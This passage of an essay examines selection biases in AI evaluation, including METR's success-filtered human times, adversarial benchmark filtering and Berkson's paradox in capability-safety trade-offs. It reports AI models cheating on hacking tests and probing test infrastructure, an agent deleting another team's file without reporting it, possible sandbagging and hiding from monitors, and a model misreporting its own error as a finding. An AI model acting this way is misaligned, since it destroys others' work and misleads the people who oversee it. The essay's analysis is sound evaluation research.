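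Pan and Pan also checked which attempts 18 earlier papers on faithfulness and related topics included in their analyses. Practices varied, sometimes within a single paper. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for illegitimate shortcuts only in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, but used every pair of questions in another analysis. Bogdan and colleagues used only correct reasoning for one benchmark and a balance of correct and incorrect reasoning for another. Other papers selected cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, or filtered only their training data. Pan and Pan chose the 18 papers by hand, so the review can't show how common the success filter is.

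Looking only at correct answers makes sense for some questions, such as whether correct proofs contain cheating. It becomes a mistake when researchers use the result to describe how a model reasons in general. Researchers should score every attempt where they can, because correcting the average afterwards is much harder. When Pan and Pan reweighted GLM-5.3's correct answers to account for the number of steps, they removed only 23 to 34% of the gap.

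### How METR times people

The best-known success filter in AI evaluation applies to human attempts. METR's task lengths are geometric means of the times people took when they succeeded, and failed attempts are left out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the time-horizon paper, used 286 successes on tasks of a minute or more. It gives the total number of attempts as 454, about 460 and 558 in different places, so between a third and a half of the attempts were not used to calculate task lengths.

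METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this rewarded guessing quickly or giving up early, because someone who was stuck could earn more by moving to another task.

People who would have taken a long time are therefore less likely to be in the average. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry estimated that the logarithms of people's times on the same task have a standard deviation of 0.78. Suppose the median professional would need 8 hours for a task, and everyone stops at 8 hours. Only the faster half finish. The average of the lower half of a bell curve is 0.80 standard deviations below the middle, so the geometric mean of the successful times is

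8 × e^(−0.80 × 0.78) = 4.3 hours

METR would record an 8-hour task as taking 4.3 hours. The same calculation for other lengths gives the following.

| True median time | Share who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of those who finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | over 99% | 59 minutes |
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |
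| 32 hours | 4% | 5.9 hours |

The bias may be even larger, because Barry could estimate the 0.78 only from successful attempts, which leave out the slowest people and so understate the spread.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a more extreme case. One task takes people from 1 to 10 hours, with every time equally likely, and another takes from 1 to 100. With an 8-hour limit, the successful times for both are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, so the two tasks appear equally long. Only their failure rates distinguish them, at about 22% for the first task and 93% for the second.

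METR sets the lengths of its longest tasks differently. Where nobody succeeded, it estimated the length, as it did for 21 of the 97 tasks the paper took from HCAST. For the AI research problems in RE-Bench, everyone had eight hours to get the best result they could. METR rated each problem at 8 hours and set the pass mark at the average result of people who had worked for 7 to 9 hours, so the times were not filtered by success. The table therefore applies mainly to tasks of a few hours.

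### Should human failures count?

Kwa and colleagues used the filter because they would have needed many more attempts to work out how a person's chance of success rises with time on each task, and attempts are expensive. A co-author, replying to the task contributor, put the cost of timing people at over $150,000.

Their other reason was that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked the right expertise. If a database expert fails a cryptography task, that is little evidence of how long a cryptographer would need. Others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

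This is a fair argument for leaving out some failures, but it doesn't justify leaving out all of them, because models give up too. Kwa and colleagues classed half of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 as premature abandonment. METR counts such a run as a failure when a model does it but excludes it from the data when a person does. Kwa and colleagues accept that this filter makes tasks look shorter and models therefore weaker, especially on long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time.

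They also counted the failures in the most direct way, by calculating a time horizon for people with the method they use for AI models. The result was about 1.5 hours. They had expected around 8, since people could work for up to 8 hours, and they attribute the low figure to the payment scheme.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's own curve for people to calculate a human 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a 22% human success rate on 16-hour tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, and its curve stayed above the human one for tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. The post proposes measuring each model by the task length at which its curve crosses the human one. On that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period.

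The comparison is more relevant to when AI will match people, but the crossing point is very unstable. The human curve has a slope of −0.38 and the Claude Opus 4.5 curve has a slope of −0.40, so a small change in either can move the crossing a long way. The post puts the crossing for Opus 4.5 at 444 billion minutes. If better-motivated people would have succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, it moves to 36 minutes. The author warns against taking the larger figure literally and calls for better human data. These results can't settle how Opus 4.5 compares with a motivated professional, because the answer depends almost entirely on how many of the human failures were due to the pay.

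METR has adjusted for human failures elsewhere. For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a follow-up from July 2025, the length of some tasks was the total time people would be expected to spend if they tried one after another until somebody succeeded. If a fraction *p* of people succeed, there will be (1 − *p*)/*p* failures on average before the first success:

adjusted time = time per success + ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × time per failure

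If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, this is the time per success divided by *p*. People completed 72.36% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, so METR multiplied every task length by 1/0.7236, or about 1.38. It made similar adjustments for two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH and AIME. It did not adjust the lengths of its own software tasks, for the reasons in the original paper, and noted that this might make its software horizons too low compared with those in other fields.

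Dividing by the success rate works well for the task with a median of 8 hours, where 4.3 hours divided by one half gives 8.6 hours. It overestimates the task with a median of 16 hours, giving 28 hours, because the adjusted time measures the labour needed to get one success from a random series of people. That can be much longer than the typical person would need with no time limit.

Claims about cost also need to account for failed runs. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would cost for the same task. But a model that succeeds one time in five needs five runs per success on average. If each run costs a tenth of what a person would, each success costs half as much as a person, plus the cost of checking which run succeeded.

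### What a failed attempt can still show

Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, offers a better way to use failed attempts. Someone who stops after 8 hours without finishing hasn't shown how long the task takes, but has shown that it takes them more than 8 hours. The method looks for the distribution of times that makes all the observations most probable:

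likelihood = product of *f*(*t*) over successes × product of *S*(*c*) over failures

Here *f*(*t*) is the probability density for finishing at time *t*, and *S*(*c*) is the probability of needing longer than *c*, the time when a person stopped.

Suppose two people finish a task in 3 and 5 hours, and two others are still working at the 8-hour limit. The geometric mean of the successes is 3.9 hours. If times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with Barry's standard deviation of 0.78, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the median is 7.5 hours. Including the failures nearly doubles the estimate, which is reasonable when half the people needed more than 8 hours.

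If those two people had given up after one hour instead, the estimate would be only 4.1 hours. Almost everyone needs more than an hour for a task like this, so two people who hadn't finished by then add very little information.

The method assumes that people's reasons for stopping are unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. METR's payment scheme makes that doubtful because it gave people an incentive to leave when they could see that a task was going badly. Treating them as typical of everyone still working would make the task look too short. Including people with the wrong expertise, who would never have finished, causes the opposite error by making the task look too long for a professional. The method also doesn't suit quick wrong guesses, because those people had stopped trying to finish. METR would need to record why each attempt ended, then count the attempts where people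 struggled for 8 hours and leave out those that were interrupted.

The overall correction is clearly upward. METR has said that survival analysis of the failures would increase its task lengths, and horizons rose when ErnestScribbler allowed for them. Barry said the March 2026 re-analysis had not yet modelled failed attempts, and METR still used the geometric mean of successful times when it updated its chart in May 2026.

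### Which errors would bend the trend

If every task length is wrong by the same proportion, the estimated doubling time doesn't change, however large the error is. When METR had contractors fix problems in its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, because the staff already knew the code. METR therefore thinks its task lengths are probably too long for an expert doing familiar work, whereas the success filter makes them too short. But using contractors instead of maintainers would affect the doubling time only if the ratio between their times changed with task length.

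For long-range forecasts, errors in the doubling time matter far more. Kwa and colleagues projected that a model would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and assuming a doubling time of 218 days. If the doubling time were twice as long, the model would reach that horizon another 4.8 years later.

The success filter has a larger effect on longer tasks. In the table of median times, it hardly changes the median for a 1-hour task but cuts the median for a 16-hour task to a third. If a model's true horizon doubled twice, from 1 hour to 4, the measured horizon would rise by 1.6 doublings. If the true horizon doubled twice more, from 4 hours to 16, the measured horizon would rise by fewer than 0.8 doublings. On this evidence alone, METR would be understating recent progress, as Kwa and colleagues thought possible.

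The estimated lengths could bias the results in the opposite direction. The task contributor had to recruit a tester, and both earned more the longer the tester reported working. The contributor trusts that tester but is wary of the incentive, and points out that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one. Estimates that are too long would exaggerate recent progress, as Cunningham worried, and would exaggerate it more if the shorter, timed tasks look too short. Barry also argues that the longest recorded lengths are probably exaggerated.

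The contributor tested part of this by repeating METR's analysis without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, and the trend barely changed. But that was in 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, and models may have failed nearly all of those tasks whatever their true lengths. Errors in the estimated lengths matter much more for models that can solve such tasks.

When METR revised its task list in January 2026, the doubling time over the whole period barely changed, from 195.8 days to 196.5, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Correcting the human times is a different change from adding tasks, but it would probably also affect the recent trend more. Because the success filter and the estimates have opposite effects, nobody can tell which way the recent trend is wrong without timing more people on long tasks and letting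 them finish.

### Questions kept because a model failed them

Benchmark designers sometimes do the reverse, running a strong model on candidate questions and keeping the ones it gets wrong. This is called adversarial filtering. Kwa and colleagues give HellaSwag (a test of choosing how a passage continues) and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard academic questions) as examples. The practice is reasonable because questions that every strong model can answer are almost useless for telling which model is best.

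A model fails a question partly because the question is hard and partly by bad luck. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 500 candidate questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of 500 others, so that it would score about 50% on the whole pool. The designer runs it once and keeps the questions it fails, about 100 from the first group and 400 from the second. The model's score on the kept questions is zero by construction, but if it tries them again, it can expect to get 80 of the 100 and 80 of the 400 right, or 32% overall.

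The model scores higher on the second attempt because its bad luck on the first doesn't repeat, not because it has improved. This is regression to the mean, in which results selected for being extreme tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A designer can reduce the effect by keeping only questions that the model fails several times. In this example, requiring five failures in a row would remove nearly all the questions from the first group, but the model would still score about 20% on a new attempt at the remaining questions.

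Even the 32% is unfairly low as a measure of the model's ability, because the kept questions over-represent its particular weaknesses. Suppose a second model is equally good on the whole pool but finds different questions hard. Its score on the kept questions depends on the correlation, *r*, between the two models' chances of success on each question. The identity for successes has a counterpart for failures, with a minus sign and the failure rate in place of the success rate, and here it gives

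expected score of the second model = 50% − 18% × *r*

If the two models find exactly the same questions hard, the second scores 32%, as the first does on its second attempt. If how hard a question is for one model is unrelated to how hard it is for the other, the second scores 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the success rates of different models across METR's tasks had an average correlation of 0.73, which would give 37%. A chart that starts with the first model's original score of zero would show a jump of 37 points between two equally capable models. A chart that used the first model's second attempt instead would still show a gain of 5 points.

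The handicap also extends to models related to the filtering model. A successor trained on much of the same data is likely to have many of the same weaknesses, so it could score lower than an equally good model from a rival developer. Comparisons between later models are safer if they all resemble the filtering model to the same degree. But when a benchmark is new, people naturally compare the latest model with those that were available when the designers wrote the benchmark.

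Adversarial filtering also concentrates answer-key errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 candidate questions, and a strong model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly. If the model never matches a wrong key, the filter keeps all 30 faulty questions and 97 sound ones. The error rate rises from 3% in the pool to 24% in the benchmark, so even a perfect model would score only 76%. Designers therefore need to check the questions that survive the filter much more carefully than the original pool.

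Comparisons with people have a similar bias. Suppose experts would also score 50% on the whole pool, and a question's difficulty for them were unrelated to its difficulty for the model. On the kept questions, the experts would score 50% and the model 32%. The experts would seem better, although both had the same score on the whole pool. The designer could make the comparison fair by giving both a random sample from the original pool.

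METR's researchers wrote the short tasks in its original list before they had seen how any model performed on them. They then dropped five of the 71 because more than one person had failed them, which slightly biased the selection in people's favour. For the list as a whole, METR mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. This is a milder form of adversarial filtering, based on the designers' judgement instead of a model's recorded failures. It could make current models look weaker than they are. It could also make progress look faster than it is across all software work, because it favours the kinds of task the designers expect models to improve on soon.

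## Trade-offs created by selection

In the 1940s some surgeons removed gallbladders to treat diabetes, because doctors had the impression that gallbladder disease and diabetes tended to occur together. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, showed in 1946 that such a link could appear in hospital records even if the two diseases were unrelated.

In an invented example, 3% of people have gallbladder inflammation, and diabetics are as likely to have it as anyone else. Over a year, the inflammation sends 15% of those who have it to hospital, diabetes sends 5% of diabetics, and other illnesses send 2% of everyone. Among the hospital's patients, 9% of those with diabetes have gallbladder inflammation, compared with 21% of those without. The share is higher among patients without diabetes because they must all have been admitted for some other reason.

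The direction of the false link depends on the comparison group, which in Berkson's example was patients with poor eyesight. If 20% of people with an eye complaint go to hospital because of it, only about 5% of the eye patients there will have gallbladder inflammation. Diabetes then seems to harm the gallbladder, although it appears protective in the same hospital's other records.

In a diagram of this example, one arrow runs from diabetes to admission and another from gallbladder inflammation to admission, with no arrow between the two diseases. Admission is a collider because the two arrows meet there. *Correcting for collider effects and sample selection bias in psychological research* (Lamp and MacKinnon, 2024) describes two mistakes researchers can make with a collider. They can study a sample restricted by it, as in the hospital example, or adjust for it in the analysis. Someone who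 compared AI models' coding and maths scores while holding their total constant would make the second mistake. With the total fixed, each extra point in coding means one point less in maths, regardless of the models' abilities.

Unlike a diagnosis, most qualities that matter in AI vary by degree. *Jumping to Conclusions*, a textbook chapter on the paradox, gives an example from volleyball. According to the chapter, height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, but teams want people who can reach high, so a short player has to jump well to get in. Among competitive players, the shorter ones therefore tend to be the better jumpers.

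### Keeping the top tenth

Let X and Y be two qualities, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of ρ in the target population. Now describe each model by the sum of its two qualities, S = X + Y, and the difference between them, D = X − Y. Their variances are

variance of S = 2(1 + ρ)

variance of D = 2(1 − ρ)

If both qualities follow a bell curve (strictly, a joint one), S and D are independent. Keeping only the models with the highest sums therefore narrows the range of S and leaves D exactly as it was. Let *k* be the fraction of S's variance that remains. Since X is half of S + D and Y is half of S − D, the correlation among the selected models is

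*r* = (*k*(1 + ρ) − (1 − ρ)) / (*k*(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ))

The spread ratio is 0.41 for the top tenth of a bell curve, so *k*, which is its square, is about 0.17. For unrelated qualities, the formula gives a correlation of (0.17 − 1) / (0.17 + 1), or −0.71. The correlation is negative because the selected models have similar totals, but their mix of the two qualities varies as much as before. If two models have the same total, the one that is higher on one quality must be lower on the other.

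| Models kept, by sum | Correlation if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Top 50% | −0.47 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Top 10% | −0.71 | −0.33 | 0.04 |
| Top 1% | −0.82 | −0.55 | −0.23 |

The last column uses the median correlation Epoch AI found between benchmarks. Scores on two typical benchmarks would look uncorrelated among the top tenth of models and slightly negatively correlated among the top hundredth.

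These figures depend on the bell shape. If two unrelated qualities were spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the correlation in the top 10% would be −0.50, and a stricter cut would not change it.

These figures depend even more on the selection rule. If the first quality counted three times as much as the second, the correlation would be −0.52 instead of −0.71. If only the first quality counted, it would be zero. Setting a separate minimum for each quality also creates no trade-off between unrelated qualities, because a model's score on one doesn't affect whether it meets the minimum for the other. If the qualities are positively related and have bell-shaped distributions, separate minimums weaken the correlation but can't make it negative. The false trade-off appears when strength in one quality can make up for weakness in the other.

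### Which models get released

Developers release models that they judge good enough on some mix of capability, safety and cost. They might accept a slightly less safe model because it is exceptionally capable, or a weaker one because it is cheap and safe, but they would shelve a model that was mediocre in every way. Customers who compared the released models would find that the more capable ones were less safe. They might conclude that developers have to give up safety to get capability, even if the two were unrelated among all the models developers trained.

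The strength of this effect depends on how companies decide which models to release. Weighing a model's safety against its commercial value creates a trade-off, while requiring a minimum level of safety regardless of capability does not. Companies probably combine the two approaches, and outsiders rarely see the models they reject.

In Sha and Zhao's data, two tests had a correlation of about +0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 among 188 better-known ones. Selection may have contributed to this reversal. Picking the 188 models with the highest sum of the two scores would lower a correlation of 0.5 to about −0.43. That is an extreme assumption because models become well known for many other reasons. Selection on these scores therefore probably explains only part of the reversal. It is similarly unclear whether the component that separates Claude models from the rest reflects training or selection.

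A real engineering trade-off exists when changing a model to improve one quality makes another worse. The most direct evidence comes from comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. In a comparison OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before training on human feedback and 74.0% afterwards, so the training did not lower its average score. But its confidence matched its accuracy much less well after the training. No comparison between companies could have isolated that decline.

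Huang and colleagues found a larger trade-off in *Safety Tax* (2025). They took models already trained to reason through problems and trained them further on examples of safe behaviour. The models gave fewer harmful answers but got worse at reasoning. Release decisions can't explain this result, because the researchers did the safety training themselves. The result applies to the training methods they tried, and another method might harm reasoning less.

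Even comparing checkpoints from before and after safety training can mislead if they come only from released models. A developer may shelve a model because safety training reduced its capabilities too much, and the published comparisons would then understate how much capability safety training usually removes. The best evidence would come from many small training runs in which a developer added a safety stage to a randomly chosen subset and tested every resulting model, including those nobody would release.

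Training can also make two faults occur together. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. If so, training that prevents cheating could also improve other behaviour.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the instructions but not the training. Dreadnode, a security company, gave 22 frontier models the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Every model was tested under all three sets, so differences between companies can't explain the fall. But four models cheated more when told not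 to, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

Kouremetis's figures also show how a false trade-off can arise without selection. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. A developer who trained a model to stop cheating could see its pass rate fall by as much as 15 points, even if the model had lost no skill. To measure how such training affects skill, evaluators therefore have to count honest solutions before and after it.

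### A tracker of cheating rates

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, where an AI agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

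The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives scores for 20 models, including these six:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
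| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Three more OpenAI models ranked just behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and the top seven were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot ranked near the bottom, above only Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, and they cheat very little. Similarly, Claude Fable 5 entered the commercial leaderboard in F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) at the top for both capability and resistance to attack. If developers had chosen which models to release based on a mix of capability and honesty, and the two were unrelated among all trained models, the most capable models in the table should cheat the most. They don't, so there is no trade-off here for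 Berkson's paradox to explain. Selecting on the sum of two traits lowers the correlation between them, so if such selection affected this sample, capability and honesty may be more positively correlated among all trained models than among the released ones.

However, other kinds of selection could produce the same pattern. For example, capability and honesty would appear to go together in a sample that combined the newest flagship models from careful companies with cheaper models from less careful ones. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from the same developer, but they differ in too many ways to tell whether capability, release date or training caused the difference in honesty.

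An earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cyber tasks in July 2026, and all of them tried to cheat (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was not related to its capability, and that the researchers suspect training methods instead. With five models, though, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.88 to 0.88. AISI also used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases. If stronger models hide their cheating better, the monitor would miss more of theirs.

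The models missing from the tracker matter most for claims about developers' methods. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 releases, of which 58 have no cheating score, and the tracker covers no models that developers rejected before release. Suppose two companies use equally good training methods, which produce models that cheat in 20% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. One releases the first model it trains. The other trains ten and releases the most honest, which would cheat in about 5% of runs. A customer would be right to prefer the second company's model, but a researcher who copied that company's training method would get models no more honest, on average, than those produced by the first company's method.

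The large differences between the released models are hard to attribute to chance. Even if every model always cheated in some scenarios and never in the others, the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 would be almost four standard errors. The order at the top is much less certain. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24. One extra scenario in which a Claude model cheated in four of five runs would account for nearly its whole gap to GPT-6.2 Astra.

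A customer can therefore conclude that some models on the market cheat far more than others on tasks like these, and that a highly capable model doesn't have to cheat often. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, fairly reports the result as news about OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. But the tracker can't show that being more capable makes models more honest, or that releasing a model's parameters makes it cheat.

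### Early stars and adult champions

A recent dispute about human talent shows how hard it can be to tell whether Berkson's paradox explains a result. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 leading adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and chess players. It concluded that the best adult performers had seldom been the best as children, and that many had practised several disciplines before they excelled at one.

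Some of the review's evidence is that few people are exceptional both when young and as adults. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% did not do so as adults, and 72% of adult international athletes had not competed internationally as juniors. According to the review, these figures together mean that the two groups are nearly 90% different people.

That finding is compatible with a very large advantage for early stars. In a group of 10,000 young athletes that included 100 junior internationals, the review's rates imply that 18 of the 100 would become adult internationals, as would about 46 of the other 9,900. Most adult internationals would come from the larger group, even though a junior international would have an 18% chance of becoming one and everyone else a chance of about 0.5%. Güllich and colleagues accept this, and put the odds for junior internationals at 49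 times those for other athletes. Even two tests with a correlation of 0.73 would produce top-1% lists that were about 83% different by the same measure.

More surprisingly, they claim that early performance and peak performance are negatively related among the very best. They compared 508 world-class athletes with 420 who reached only national class, and 330 Nobel laureates with 1,595 nominees who never won. In both comparisons, the more successful group had done worse early on. In a comparison of only 24 chess players, those who reached the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those who reached only fourth to tenth place, but had been rated 62 points lower at age 14.

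Critics soon raised Berkson's paradox. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who called the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection". A commenter on the blog The Common Reader explained that if people can enter an elite sample through early or adult success, those with poor early records must have done very well later, while former child stars can qualify with more modest adult results.

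Güllich and colleagues had already considered two statistical explanations in their review, range restriction and regression to the mean. They rejected both because neither would explain a negative relation, or why practice in one discipline predicts more success among juniors but less among the best adults. This reasoning is a good answer to range restriction, but it doesn't answer the critics, because Berkson's paradox can reverse a correlation.

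But the critics' simplest explanation doesn't fit the study's design either, because the comparisons of athletes, scientists and chess players all grouped people by what they achieved as adults. Suppose early and adult performance correlate at 0.5 in the whole population. Selecting the top 10% by the sum of the two changes the correlation to −0.33, as in the table above, but selecting the top 10% by adult performance alone gives a correlation of +0.23. The commenter suggested starting with elite adults and looking back at their early years, which is close to what the review did in these comparisons.

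The critics can still be right if early success helps people enter the adult elite for reasons other than their adult ability. A former child star may have a place in a training programme, a sponsor or a famous name, and an early reputation could help a scientist get nominated for a Nobel Prize. If early and adult performance have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population and the top 10% are selected, the correlation among those selected turns negative once early performance has about a sixth of the weight of adult performance in selection. If only the top 1% are selected, a weight of one fifth gives a correlation of −0.22. The effects the review reports for slow early progress correspond to correlations of roughly −0.20 to −0.27, so a modest advantage for former stars could produce all of them.

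Nobody in the dispute has measured that advantage, so the critics have shown that selection could create the pattern, but not that it did. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint about research on expertise, comes closest, with simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics in which relations weakened or reversed depending on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite. A result that changes so much with the definition is a poor basis for telling parents or coaches to avoid early specialisation. Tracking whole groups of children over time, including those who give up, would give much better evidence. The review's own forward-looking figures strongly favour the early stars.

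### When the label is wrong

*The Collider Bias Theory of (Not Quite) Everything*, an online essay, argues that the paradox is common and often neglected, though its title indicates that it doesn't explain everything. That may be true, but people who know about the paradox can invoke it to explain almost any surprising correlation in a selected sample.

Range restriction alone can explain many results. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, discuss studies that found almost no correlation between experts' cognitive ability and their skill. Researchers often attribute this to range restriction, since people of low ability seldom become experts. Such selection can hide a correlation without reversing it, and calling it Berkson's paradox would wrongly suggest that greater ability appeared to be a disadvantage.

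The formula for the top tenth also shows how far selection alone can lower a correlation. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 across all models and −0.5 among the top 10% by their sum, selection accounts for the fall from 0.73 to 0.04. The further fall to −0.5 must have another cause, such as chance in a small sample or developers who have begun to specialise.

Selection can also exaggerate a real trade-off. If capability and safety had a correlation of −0.3 among all trained models, the top 10% by the sum of the two scores would show a correlation of −0.83. It would be wrong to dismiss the whole figure as Berkson's paradox, or to use it to measure how much capability developers give up for safety.

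Capability and honesty can trade off against each other even when the best models lead on both. A company with more money and better researchers can make its models more capable and more honest than a rival's, while still losing some capability with each extra round of safety training. GPT-6.2 Astra's place at the top of Gray Swan's test shows that a model can be both capable and honest, but OpenAI would have to compare versions of the same model to find out how much capability was lost in making it more honest.

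## From test scores to real work and to risk

Evaluators can't let a model attempt a serious attack to find out whether it could carry one out. Tests of dangerous capabilities therefore use something easier, such as a simulated computer network or hard questions about laboratory work. A model that could do the dangerous task should also manage the easier one. A model that fails the test therefore probably can't do the dangerous task, but passing doesn't show that it can.

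Bayes' rule shows how unequal the two results are. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model can do the dangerous task. If it can, it passes the easier test 95% of the time. If it can't, it still passes half the time, because the test is easier. Then

chance it is capable after failing = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 1%

chance it is capable after passing = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 17%

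A failure cuts the evaluator's suspicion that the model can do the dangerous task to about a ninth of what it was, while a pass less than doubles it. A model that passes is still probably incapable of the task, but the test no longer gives much reason to think so.

How much a failure should reassure us depends on the assumption that a capable model passes 95% of the time. If the evaluator gives the model poor instructions, too few tools or too little time, a capable model might pass only 60% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability that the model is capable only from 10% to 8%. A capable model might also do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns of this and describes better automated monitors for catching it. A test can also fail a capable model by demanding something that the dangerous task doesn't, such as a strict answer format.

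Tests of this kind stop working as models improve. Once models that can't do the dangerous task pass as often as those that can, 95% of the time, a pass leaves the estimated chance that a model can do it at exactly 10%, and hardly any model fails. Evaluators then need a harder test, which costs more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 by the hundred thousand dollars spent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, which the post estimates would cost more than a million dollars.

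### Epoch AI's own work

Passing a test that is easier than a job doesn't show that a model can do the job, so Epoch AI gave models some of its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes five categories of task, covering work such as designing graphics, planning research projects and analysing data. The models have to find the background information and use the tools themselves. Epoch AI marks the results against a rubric that lists what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

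In November 2026, Hong reported on six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which top the ECI with roughly equal scores. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% under hand grading, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

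Such a gap between two models with the same ECI isn't surprising. If the ECI correlated with the quality of real work at 0.73, the typical figure for two benchmarks, two models with equal ECI scores would differ in that quality by about three quarters of a standard deviation on average. A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the previous pair. GPT-6 Astra had the higher ECI, 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

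The 17-point lead is uncertain. If the November round covered five categories, as October's did, the lead is an average of five differences. If the categories are treated as a sample of all the work Epoch AI does, the lead would be distinguishable from chance only if those differences had a standard deviation below about 14 points. One or two categories in which GPT-6.2 Astra did as well as Fable 5.2 would be enough to push the standard deviation above that.

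A different choice of tasks reverses the order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. They left out fields such as government and real estate to measure the work where the best models are most valuable. Epoch AI's test is better evidence for a research organisation much like Epoch AI, while a chip designer would learn more from GDPx. Its overall ranking may still not help the chip designer, since Kan and colleagues also call GPT-6.2 Astra, its top model, bad at software engineering.

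Six models are far too few to show how well the ECI predicts real work. Even if the two were unrelated, a sample of six could easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8. The six are also among the leading models, and a sample that narrow weakens whatever correlation exists. The more useful result is that all six models fell short of the standard, which is true whatever the correlation.

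The remaining distance to automation is harder to judge. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the rubric doesn't put models 65% of the way there, because they may be collecting the easier points. In October's round, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A research plan with that mistake could score well on most rubric items and still be useless. Even without such mistakes, a model that independently met each of ten rubric items 82% of the time would meet all ten only 14% of the time.

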